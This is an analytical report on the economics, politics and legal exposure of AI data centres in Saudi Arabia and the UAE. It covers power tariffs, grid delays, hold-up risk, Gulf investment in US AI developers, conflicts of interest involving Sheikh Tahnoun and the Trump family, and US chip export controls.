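Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, claims a much larger saving. He said that plentiful power "at the right price" cuts the total cost of AI infrastructure by 20–30%, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*. For Epoch's site, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion a year, about three to four times the entire electricity bill, so cheap power cannot produce such a saving against an average American site.

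Cheap power could explain Amin's figure if he is comparing with a British site. Oxford Economics' comparison implies that British industry pays about 35 cents per kWh. At that price Epoch's site would cost $10.4 billion a year, and moving to the Saudi tariff would save about 20%. Amin's figure may also include cheap loans, land or other incentives. A customer should ask which country he is comparing with, and whether the total includes the chips.

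### What six months are worth

A promised early start may be worth more than the low tariff. Suppose a company has bought $30 billion of servers for a 1 GW site and the grid connection arrives six months late. Epoch puts the annual cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price, which covers depreciation and financing, so the delay would cost $3.6 billion. With American-style cooling, the site would need more than 14 years at the Saudi tariff to save as much.

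This assumes that the servers lose value just as fast when they are switched off, because better chips keep coming out. If the company could instead use them for an extra six months at the end, it would lose only the cost of financing them for that time. At 10% a year, that is $1.5 billion, still about six years of tariff savings. A company that can postpone delivery of its servers avoids most of this cost.

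The delay also postpones income. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated that an AI cloud business could earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, or $5 billion to $6 billion in six months. *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (Modo Energy, 2026) gives a wider range of $9.7 billion to $25 billion a year, based on published contracts. Adding the costs of idle servers to these sums would count the same loss twice, because the income would have paid for the servers.

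By September 2026 the highest estimate had risen to $100 billion. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives that figure for a leading developer that sells answers from its own models and has customers for every chip. Few companies are in that position. For a landlord or a second-tier cloud company, the contract prices are a better guide.

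American companies already pay heavily to start sooner. Many build a gas-fired power station beside the data centre, at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers, according to Holbrook and colleagues. They count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such plants and expect the plants to power about 3 GW of American computers by the end of 2026. Modo Energy puts the full cost of on-site gas power at 12.5 cents per kWh. At that rate, electricity for Epoch's site would cost $295 million a year more than at the average grid price.

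That premium limits what the Gulf's speed is worth. If a company can get its own power station running in Texas as soon as Saudi Arabia can connect its data centre, staying in the United States costs it $295 million a year rather than several billion. The Saudi tariff is worth more in this comparison, however. Compared with an American site that runs on its own gas, Saudi power at 4.8 cents would save about $550 million a year if both sites cooled equally efficiently, or $440 million if the Saudi site had a PUE of 1.5.

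### Is the Gulf really faster?

The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT, promises a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30 months, but its catalogue does not define when that period begins. A company that applied today would expect power no later than March to June 2029.

Waits in the United States vary too much for a single comparison. Alshehri and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's estimate of one to three years on average, and more than seven in places such as Northern Virginia. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, also found waits of up to seven years in some regions. The wait Saudi Arabia promises is therefore much shorter than the longest American waits, but no shorter than an ordinary one.

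The World Economic Forum (WEF) draws a sharper contrast in its October 2026 report, which gives two to five years for the Middle East and North Africa and more than ten in mature markets, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could add $1 trillion to Mena economy* (2026). Ten years looks too long for most of the United States, and the WEF wrote the report with a Saudi media group. Five years would also be twice the Saudi ministry's limit.

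The size of a connection queue can be misleading, as it is in Texas. In August the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 GW, about five times the state's record demand. It later left 302 GW of requests out of its first group study and put only 66 GW in the top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Many of the other projects will probably never be built. But serious developers are held up too, because ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 MW or more on 3 August. By 28 November there was no public sign that it had resumed. Its reports on this are due on 10 December.

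The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is trying to shorten the wait. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. PJM, the largest of them, proposed in November to study new power stations and new customers together in a one-year study, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A developer would then have its study in late 2028 and still have to wait for any new lines. A Saudi connection that arrived on time could well come sooner.

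Holland & Knight warns in *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) that the six proposals differ on cost, on when the grid operator may cut a site's power, and on whether a project must bring its own supply. A company should therefore compare a Gulf site with a particular American one.

On-site power isn't always a quick way to avoid the queue. At the end of 2025, gas engines took 15 to 24 months to arrive and the larger ones up to 10 more to install, according to Pandey and colleagues. Turbines based on jet engines took 18 to 36 months. An air-pollution permit can add a year or more, and permit delays have forced Oracle and Nebius to switch some American projects to fuel cells. A company starting from nothing could easily need as long as the Saudi ministry promises, though one that has already secured its turbines would be faster.

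The Saudi timetable is largely untested at this scale. The first 100 MW at Oxagon is due, at best, about three years after Neom and DataVolt agreed on the campus. Oxagon may be unusually slow, because it is far from the main cities and Robin Mills of the consultancy Qamar Energy understands that it will have its own local power supply. Most other Saudi projects are near Riyadh, Dammam and Jeddah, where Mills says there is plenty of generation. Government bodies have also helped Humain find sites near existing substations. Amin said they took less than six weeks to identify 211 plots with access to more than 14 GW.

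### Cheap loans and quick permits

The yearly cost of a $44 billion site depends heavily on interest rates. If a company pays for the servers over five years and everything else over 15, a fall in its cost of capital from 10% to 9% cuts its yearly payments by about $300 million, which is more than it would save from the Saudi tariff. But if lenders and investors want one percentage point more because the site is within range of Iranian drones, the company loses more than the tariff saves.

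Saudi state loans cover only part of the cost so far. Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund agreed on $1.2 billion to build 250 MW, or $4.8 billion per gigawatt. That is about a third of Epoch's $14 billion for the building and other non-IT costs, and a ninth of the $44 billion total. The interest rate is not public. If it were three percentage points below a 10% market rate over 15 years, the discount would be worth about $100 million a year per gigawatt. A state fund that also invested in the chips on easy terms could offer far more, since most of the money is spent on chips.

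Saudi Arabia's waiver of customs duty on GPUs is a one-time saving of $300 million for each percentage point of duty on $30 billion of hardware. It gives Saudi Arabia an advantage only over countries that charge duty on the same equipment.

Fast permits are worth something only when permitting is what delays the project. MCIT promises land in less than two months and a building permit within two months of receiving the master plan. If the grid connection still takes 27 months, getting the building permit six months sooner may not bring the opening forward at all. Fast permits would matter more for a site that already has power or plans to generate its own. In Texas, by contrast, the governor stopped environmental permits for data centres from 21 September until mid-November.

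### Whether local grids can keep up

The Gulf's advantage in speed depends on keeping power supply ahead of demand. The World Economic Forum warned in October that electricity capacity in the Middle East and North Africa needs to grow by 40% by 2030 but is on course for only 15%, according to The Tribune's *MENA must classify AI data centres as critical loads*. The warning repeats figures that Obeid and Abulenein published in May for the Forum and its Saudi partner, so it is not a second estimate. They noted that the figures did not yet fully count demand from AI. The figures also cover countries with much weaker grids and less money than the Gulf monarchies.

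Saudi Arabia looks better than that average. It has about 24 GW of new capacity under construction, according to the investment adviser in Arab News. That equals 31% of its record demand, though some of it will replace old oil-fired plants. AI demand is harder to predict. Alshehri and colleagues estimate that data centres could use between 2.8% and 11.6% of the country's electricity in 2030, and call the low case a credible basis for planning.

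The UAE would have more trouble with its largest plan, the full 5 GW campus, which would add about a quarter to national electricity consumption. The government is now considering spreading the campus over several sites, but Zanon points out in The National that each site would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. The extra cost could offset much of the saving from cheap power, and the extra connections could delay the project.

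AI training also puts an unusual strain on a grid. Thousands of chips may calculate at full power, pause together to exchange results, and start again, so the site's demand can swing sharply. If several large sites disconnect at once during a fault, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the grid. After an incident on 22 July 2026, PJM has asked for rules to keep computing sites connected through such faults. Batteries can smooth the swings, but the operator has to pay for them. The WEF wants Gulf governments and their neighbours to treat AI sites as a special class of customer and to require demand forecasts from any project above 10 MW.

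A company negotiating with a Gulf government should therefore care more about the connection date than about a small cut in the tariff. For Epoch's site, a price cut of one cent per kWh saves $71 million a year, while each month that $30 billion of servers sit without power costs about $600 million. A contract that made the state-owned utility pay for late delivery would protect the company against the larger loss.

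## How host governments and investors can gain influence over AI companies

A government that sells a data centre its electricity, leases it the land and issues its permits might ask for favours as well as payment, such as early access to new models, limits on what a chatbot tells users about the ruling family, or silence about human rights abuses. Gulf governments could press for these favours through their control of the site, the money a company has already spent there, shares in the company, or the promise of more investment. They could also try to influence the officials in Washington who decide which chips the Gulf may buy.

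There is much more evidence that Gulf states have the means to pressure an AI developer than that they have done so. Two of the sharpest warnings come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats on Emirati money and US policy. Neither Amodei's published remarks nor the report gives an example of a Gulf government making a developer alter a model or withdraw a criticism. But private demands leave few traces, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

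### Control of the site

A foreign tenant in Abu Dhabi would probably rent from Khazna and buy power from a state-backed utility that it could not easily replace. The state could put pressure on the tenant without breaking a contract. It could postpone a substation, delay the permit for a second building, refuse visas to engineers, or cut the tenant's power before its neighbours' on a hot afternoon. All of these can happen for innocent reasons, so the state could easily deny applying pressure. The best evidence would be unequal treatment, such as a foreign tenant waiting a year for a connection that G42 or Humain gets on time.

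A host may not need to demand access to models, because developers are keen to sell it, as OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi show. Asking for a version that follows local rules on speech would be more delicate. Outsiders could test for such a version by asking the service the same questions inside and outside the country, in Arabic and English, about the royal families, political prisoners or the war in Sudan. Different answers would show that someone had restricted the model, but not whether the government had asked for this or the company had acted out of caution.

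A company's silence about a host government's conduct is the hardest concession to detect, and the government may get it without asking. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, left the board of Neom in protest after the Saudi state murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The backlash in Silicon Valley soon faded, and Altman has reportedly been trying since early 2026 to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf sovereign funds. A company seeking that funding has an obvious reason to avoid criticising Gulf governments.

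The most explicit public threat so far came in October 2026, when the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned Gulf governments, funds and companies to give nothing to AI companies "aiding invasions". The warning covered finance, equity, land and energy, EnterpriseAM reported. A frightened host might ask its tenants to drop work for the US military.

### When the money is already spent

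A company has the most bargaining power before it builds, when several governments are competing for its project. Once it has built an expensive data centre that it cannot move, the host can change the terms. Economists call this hold-up. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described how it develops over time for multinational companies. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls his theory the best-known model of relations between multinationals and host governments.

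Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a host government gains power over a foreign company after the company has invested. An oil or mining company gets generous terms at first because the host needs its money and skills and nobody knows whether the project will succeed. Once the wells or mines are producing, that risk has passed and the company cannot easily withdraw its investment. The host then asks for higher taxes, more local control or outright ownership. Saudi Arabia's oil industry followed this course. Standard Oil of California won its concession in 1933, and the venture grew into Aramco. The Saudi state bought out the American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980.

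For an AI site, the same calculation starts with the electricity bill. Epoch AI's gigawatt of computers would use 9.3 TWh a year in a Saudi building with a PUE of 1.5, so each extra cent per kWh would add $93 million to the annual bill.

Suppose the company owns the whole $44 billion site, and the host raises the tariff five years after the site opens, just after the company has installed new servers. The building, power equipment and other non-IT items cost $14 billion. If they last 15 years, about $9.3 billion of their value remains, and the company would lose nearly all of it by leaving. If the move also kept $30 billion of servers idle for six months, that would cost another $3.6 billion. Leaving would cost $12.9 billion in all.

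If the company stayed, it would pay the higher tariff for the building's remaining ten years. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, each extra cent per kWh would cost it about $570 million in today's money. The host could therefore add about 22 cents to a tariff of 4.8 cents before leaving became cheaper. A Gulf government is unlikely to go that far, but a two-cent rise would cost the company $187 million a year, and staying would still be cheaper than leaving.

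An extra $187 million a year matters little to an oil state. A host with this kind of leverage might prefer to demand something the company would otherwise refuse, such as compliance with local content rules or free computing for the host's security services.

The example also assumes that another site with power is ready. If the company had to wait two years for a connection in the United States, its idle servers would cost $14.4 billion instead of $3.6 billion. Long waits for grid connections in the United States attract companies to the Gulf, and they also make it harder for those companies to move back.

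#### Why a data centre is not an oil well

The company is in a much stronger position if it rents. G42 is paying to build Stargate UAE, so if an American tenant left, most of the stranded investment would be G42's. A tenant that also rented its servers might lose only the penalty in the lease, while one that owned them would also lose the use of them during the move. G42 would be left with a specialised building and few possible customers for a gigawatt of capacity. The tenant could then be the one demanding better terms, and OpenAI still had that option in September 2026 because it had not signed a lease.

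Servers also age much faster than oil fields. Every few years the company has to decide where to put the next set, and it may choose another country if the host has treated it badly. The host therefore has the most influence just after new servers arrive, and less as they lose value. A company can arrange for its lease to end, or at least for the right to leave, when the servers are due for replacement. It can also ship newer servers out if export rules and local customs officers allow it.

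A contract can fix the electricity tariff, and the Saudi communications ministry is offering to do so for 15 years. That would prevent the simplest form of hold-up, in which the state raises the price once the data centre is built. It would offer less protection against late permits or requests to make a chatbot friendlier to the government, because no contract can list every such possibility. The company would also need a court or arbitrator whose decision the state would obey.

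Host governments also have to protect their reputations with investors. Saudi Arabia has built only a small part of the data centre capacity it plans, so most of the investors it needs have yet to commit. Pressuring the first investors would deter the rest and could send them to Abu Dhabi. This protection should last while the kingdom is still adding capacity. It would weaken if expansion stalled or the government became desperate for cash, and the war has made both more likely.

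American control of the chips is probably the strongest restraint on host governments. A host that seized a data centre would have machines that lose much of their value within five years, and it would need US permission to replace them, whereas a host that seized an oil field could hire engineers and go on selling oil. The threat of seizure is therefore much weaker than it was in oil, at least while Washington and the host both expect Washington to react.

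Hold-up would probably leave more evidence than pressure through permits. Outsiders could look for a change in the official tariff, an arbitration claim, or a large write-down in a listed company's accounts. They could also look for a new deal to supply the government soon after a dispute over the site.

### Amodei's memo and the case for Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, though Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought a large stake that year from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. In July 2025 WIRED obtained an internal message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei admitted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

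Amodei argued that accepting Gulf investment would help Anthropic keep up with competitors. In the memo, he estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and said that staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder without it. He called the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

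*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes Amodei describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". No developer would fall behind if all of them refused Gulf money, but once some accept it, a company that refuses alone loses ground without keeping the money out of the industry. Amodei wished the industry had taken a common position, but concluded that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company".

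The weakness of this argument is that any company can also use it to justify the next step. If a rival accepts a Gulf data centre, the same reasoning favours accepting one too. Amodei tried to set a limit by seeking investment that was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage. But he also conceded in the memo that the prospect of money in future rounds gives investors "some soft power", and that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things. He was worried about what investors might ask for, but did not report that they had asked for it.

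Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined the round in September 2025. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA liked Anthropic's lead in business software and code, an ordinary commercial motive. QIA invested again in February and May 2026, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX co-led the $30 billion February round, joined the $65 billion May round and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

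Anthropic seems to have kept Gulf money separate from its choice of sites, at least at first. Its $50 billion data centre plan of November 2025 was for sites in the United States (O'Brien, 2025, *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800 permanent jobs*). The Intercept (2026) argued that Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments seem to cover China but not Abu Dhabi, whose royal family controls MGX. The difference in treatment is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not show that MGX asked for it, since Anthropic made its case against China long before MGX invested.

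Anthropic's need for Gulf money now looks smaller than the memo suggested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could probably have stayed at the frontier without its Gulf investors. But Amodei could not have known that a year earlier, and Anthropic still has to pay for about $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count.

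### What Gulf investors own, and what it entitles them to

MGX has invested in three leading American developers that compete with one another. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (June 2026), these investments gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state.

| Developer | Known Gulf investors | Largest recent round with Gulf money | Size and rights |
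|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA, Abu Dhabi Investment Council, and vehicles linked to Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC | $65 billion, May 2026 | Each below 5% in October 2026; public shares carry one vote each |
| OpenAI | MGX | $122 billion, March 2026 (MGX co-led) | Not public |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, QIA, Humain | $20 billion, January 2026 | Not public |

The size of MGX's stake in Anthropic is only roughly known. MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). That gain alone is more than 1% of the $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion at which investors had expected the listing to value the company. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) found that, as of Anthropic's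 October filing, no Gulf investor held the 5% that would have required the company to name it, so MGX's stake was below that level.

A stake of that size carries little formal power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and a trust elects most of the board. The public shares together have the other 49.9%, so an investor with 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the vote. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* names Spark Capital as the only venture firm known to have a board seat, and no Gulf fund has announced one.

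The promise of more money can give an investor more influence than votes, as Amodei recognised in his memo. Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure than it was in 2025, because it has a large cash reserve and can sell shares to the public. OpenAI is more exposed. MGX made its fifth follow-on investment in the company in the March round, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX also part-owns the landlord at Stargate UAE, and its co-founder Mubadala is an OpenAI customer. If OpenAI offended Abu Dhabi, it could put future investment, the Stargate UAE building and a set of contracts at risk.

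An investor with stakes in several rivals can also favour the most accommodating one, which would drive the race to the bottom even if the investor never threatened anyone. The clearest sign to outsiders would be new funding that repeatedly arrives just before or after a developer agrees to build in the investor's country or supply its government. A single case would be weak evidence, since companies that work together often invest in each other.

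### Sheikh Tahnoun's roles

Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, is on several sides of these negotiations. He chairs both the country's sovereign wealth fund and G42, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and also chairs MGX, according to Semafor. He oversees more than $1.3 trillion of his own and the government's money, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside secret crypto deal between Abu Dhabi 'Spy Sheikh' and Trump-linked firm*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

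Abu Dhabi is unusually easy to do business with because Tahnoun can bring together finance, buildings and government approval. But a dispute over one of these could affect the others. A developer that refused a request from the security services would be refusing the chairman of its landlord and, in OpenAI's case, of one of its main investors. The developer could worry about its lease or funding even if Tahnoun never linked them to the request.

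### Emirati money and the Trump family

Tahnoun's influence may also reach the government that licenses the chips. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, Aryam Investment 1, an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoun, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial. The Trump family had founded the cryptocurrency company with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the company. Aryam paid half at once, and $187 million of that went to Trump family entities, according to the Hindustan Times summary. The Senate Democrats say at least $31 million went to the Witkoffs.

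The deal gave Aryam two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. According to the Senate Democrats, Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, took those seats. In May 2025 MGX used World Liberty's new digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. That greatly increased the amount of USD1 in use, and so the interest World Liberty could earn on the reserves.

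The public learned of the stake only in January 2026, when the Journal reported it from company documents. In *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto company* (Weiss, 2026), a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed the deal but called any link to the government's decisions on chips "100% false". The White House said the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were "no conflicts of interest". G42 did not immediately respond. According to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*, Trump denied knowing about the investment and said his sons and family handled the business.

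The relationship has since grown. The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (2026) reported in August that Tahnoun and co-investors also held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. The White House again denied any conflict of interest. American regulators required Tahnoun's investment vehicle to sign a rare agreement not to interfere in the bank's management, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, which was also summarising the Journal. AI companies could ask a government-backed shareholder for a similar promise, but the shareholder would still have influence over a company that hoped for more funding.

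#### Did the money change US policy?

The payments, board seats and later chip approvals are on record, but there is no public evidence that anyone agreed to exchange one for another. Critics rely on the timing and the people involved. Tahnoun had sought advanced chips from the Biden administration, which worried that they might help China. He visited the White House in March 2025, and two months later the new administration agreed in outline to let the UAE have about 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Senate Democrats list ten government actions since the deal that benefited the UAE, including faster reviews of foreign investment and a $1.4 billion arms sale. The sale went ahead despite objections in Congress about Emirati weapons reaching a militia in Sudan.

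Some items on the list are weak evidence of a bargain. Trump's repeal of Biden's limits on chip exports, for example, helped many countries that had bought nothing from his family. Closer ties with Abu Dhabi also began under Biden, whose White House arranged meetings between Tahnoun and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in June 2023, according to Powers. Microsoft and the UAE made a $1.5 billion deal the following April.

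A year after the outline agreement, the US government had approved only a fraction of the chips, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). Adamson saw this as a sign of hesitancy in Congress and the administration. The delay is some evidence against the idea that Tahnoun had bought the decision, although Washington gave the UAE much broader access in July 2026.

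The conflict of interest is serious even if there was no bargain. Officials who negotiate with Tahnoun know that he is a business partner of the president's family, and some may hesitate to refuse him. AI companies depend on those officials to insist on security at Gulf sites and to respond if a host mistreats an American tenant. Outsiders can check whether officials are doing so mainly through financial disclosures, congressional inquiries and the written reasons for each export decision, but in this case the disclosures revealed nothing for a year.

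### Who depends on whom

Many analysts think the main influence is Washington's over the Gulf states. Powers compares Gulf spending on American AI to "protection money", because the royal families hope that financing an industry the American state depends on will lead Washington to help keep them in power. Gulf states have done something similar since the 1970s, when they began putting their oil earnings into American banks and government debt.

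There is good evidence that the United States has leverage over Gulf governments and investors. In the best-documented case of pressure in the relationship, US officials persuaded G42 to give up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments. G42's current right to buy advanced chips without a licence runs out in April 2027 unless Washington extends it or G42 becomes an American company. The Gulf has also put a great deal of property within reach of US courts and regulators. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. If Abu Dhabi seized an American company's servers, Washington could freeze Emirati assets worth far more.

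Gulf investors also need American AI companies to do well. Powers warns that if companies such as OpenAI ran short of money, the Gulf's finances and its plans for data centres could suffer too. A fund that has invested billions of dollars in a developer has little reason to ruin its business over a tariff.

Soliman told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf. He finds a complete reversal of the policy hard to imagine, even if Democrats gained power. He also expects open-source models, abundant energy and careful investment to make the Gulf more independent, until no outside power can fully control its access to AI.

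If Soliman is right about the lock-in, a sudden break is unlikely, and companies have less reason to fear losing a whole site. But the same ties make it harder for Washington to punish a host. American companies with billions of dollars at stake in the Gulf would lobby against cutting off the region's chip supply, and the president's family has an interest in good relations with Abu Dhabi. Washington's threat to cut off chips is still believable if a host seizes a data centre, but much less so if the host only asks a company to make its chatbot slightly more polite about the country's rulers.

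## Checking whose law and licence conditions govern a data centre

A host government can press a tenant informally or give it legally binding orders. Up to four states may have legal authority over an AI data centre: the host state, the operator's home state, the tenant's home state and the state that licensed the chips. To find out which state can give which orders, a company needs to identify the owners of the building, the chips and the model, and trace each one to its ultimate parent.

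### One site, four sources of authority

Suppose OpenAI runs a model at Stargate UAE, in a building that Khazna owns, on Nvidia chips that Oracle owns and rents to OpenAI. This arrangement is only an illustration, because the real contracts are not public.

| Source of authority | Government here | What it can order | How it can enforce the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | UAE | Searches, disclosure of data, removal of content, closure | Police, courts, permits, electricity |
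| Operator's home state | UAE | How Khazna runs the building and whom it serves | Fines, licences, ownership |
| Tenant's home state | United States | Disclosure of data that OpenAI controls, limits on its sales | Warrants, fines, prosecution |
| State that licensed the chips | United States | Who may receive the chips, and who may use them | Penalties, refusal of further chips |

Emirati law applies to everything and everyone on the site. Police can enter the building, and the country's cybercrime law covers what people publish online as well as hacking. The UAE's 2021 data protection law would not restrict the security services, because it exempts the personal data they hold.

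American law still applies to OpenAI abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a US provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. An older statute generally bars US providers from giving the contents of users' messages directly to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain's does. If an Emirati prosecutor demanded a user's conversations, OpenAI might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Khazna would not face this conflict, because the UAE is both its home state and the data centre's host, and it could let the police in.

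In a conflict like this, the outcome depends largely on which company holds what each government wants. The UAE can enforce its law against the machines, and the United States can do the same to OpenAI's executives and bank accounts. If OpenAI signed its contracts through an Emirati subsidiary, the UAE could also fine that subsidiary or prosecute its managers.

A different operator or tenant would change the result. If Microsoft ran its own building in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have three of the four roles. At Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, Nebius would be subject to Dutch and European Union law, but its Nvidia chips would still be subject to American export rules.

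### Washington's chip rules, 2023 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those export controls. Its October 2022 controls were aimed at China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them, and from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to several other groups of countries. All six Gulf monarchies were in one of these groups, D:4, which consists of countries that Washington watches over missile technology.

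The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security measures. Most countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, would have had a basic quota of about 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, with more for approved companies.

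The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the diffusion rule. BIS went back to enforcing the 2023 requirement, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), so exports to the Gulf still needed licences. BIS left the diffusion rule unenforced until it formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, which also removed the rule's export control on the weights of advanced models. The United States now regulates the movement of chips to the Gulf much more closely than that of the models that run on them.

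The UAE's outline agreement, also from May 2025, reportedly allowed 500,000 chips a year, which would fill 1.2 to 1.7 GW of data centre capacity, more than all of Stargate UAE. G42 would get 100,000 of the chips, and the rest were for American companies operating in the UAE. The total was a political ceiling, and exporters still had to get licences.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each allocation is enough for roughly 80 MW of data-centre capacity and is about a third of the yearly share reported for G42. The approvals mattered mainly because they let American chips go directly to state-backed Gulf companies as well as to American cloud companies with sites in the region.

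### What the UAE gained in July 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and into group A:5, which includes most of Washington's European allies. Some reports took this to mean that the UAE now had the same access to American technology as a European country. For AI chips, it doesn't. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the text of the rule, keeps the licence requirement for the UAE and exempts only approved recipients:

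- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42, including G42 Cloud, and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. In the Stargate example, Oracle could import the chips for OpenAI without a licence. Khazna is not on the approved list. G42 and MGX own it, but the rule extends approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies, so Khazna might need a licence if it bought the chips itself. BIS has promised only to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

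Anthropic is not on the list either. It could rent computers from Amazon or Google in the UAE, but it should first ask BIS whether a company that only rents time on the chips counts as an end user. Other companies can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process "undefined" and warns that many private Emirati companies may gain little from the rule in the near term.

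G42's approval is the least secure, because G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April to avoid applying again, and BIS did not define the term. American export-control experts had never seen such a condition before, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming one could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority of the shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about such a sale. The note that has legal force is stricter than BIS's explanation of it. Under the note, the approval ends automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American.

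If the approval lapsed, G42 could probably keep using chips it had already received, but it would need permission to buy more. A tenant whose landlord supplies the servers should settle in the lease what happens if the approval lapses. If G42 became an American company, the US government would gain authority over the operator as well as the tenant and the chips, and the UAE would have only the powers of a host country.

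Saudi Arabia did not get this upgrade and remains in D:4, so Humain needs American permission for its chips, as does any American company that wants to install them in the kingdom. The eight companies on the UAE list therefore face more licensing risk in Riyadh than in Abu Dhabi, but the difference is much smaller for other developers.

### The conditions, and who checks them

The Commerce Department said the November 2025 approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. US law keeps most licence details confidential. A company choosing a site should ask the landlord for any licence conditions that would affect the tenant, since a breach by the landlord could stop the supply of chips to both.

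| Subject | What is publicly known | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Required by the 2025 approvals; details confidential | The licence holder, then BIS |
| Reporting | Required by the 2025 approvals; details confidential | BIS |
| Customers | Limits on computing for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China | Chip exporter and data centre, then BIS |
| Chinese equipment | G42 promised to remove it; the July rule contains no explicit ban | Microsoft under its contract, and US officials |

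BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities on diversion. The officer has to cover far more than AI chips in one of the world's busiest trading hubs, so exporters and the companies that run the computers have to do most of the daily checking.

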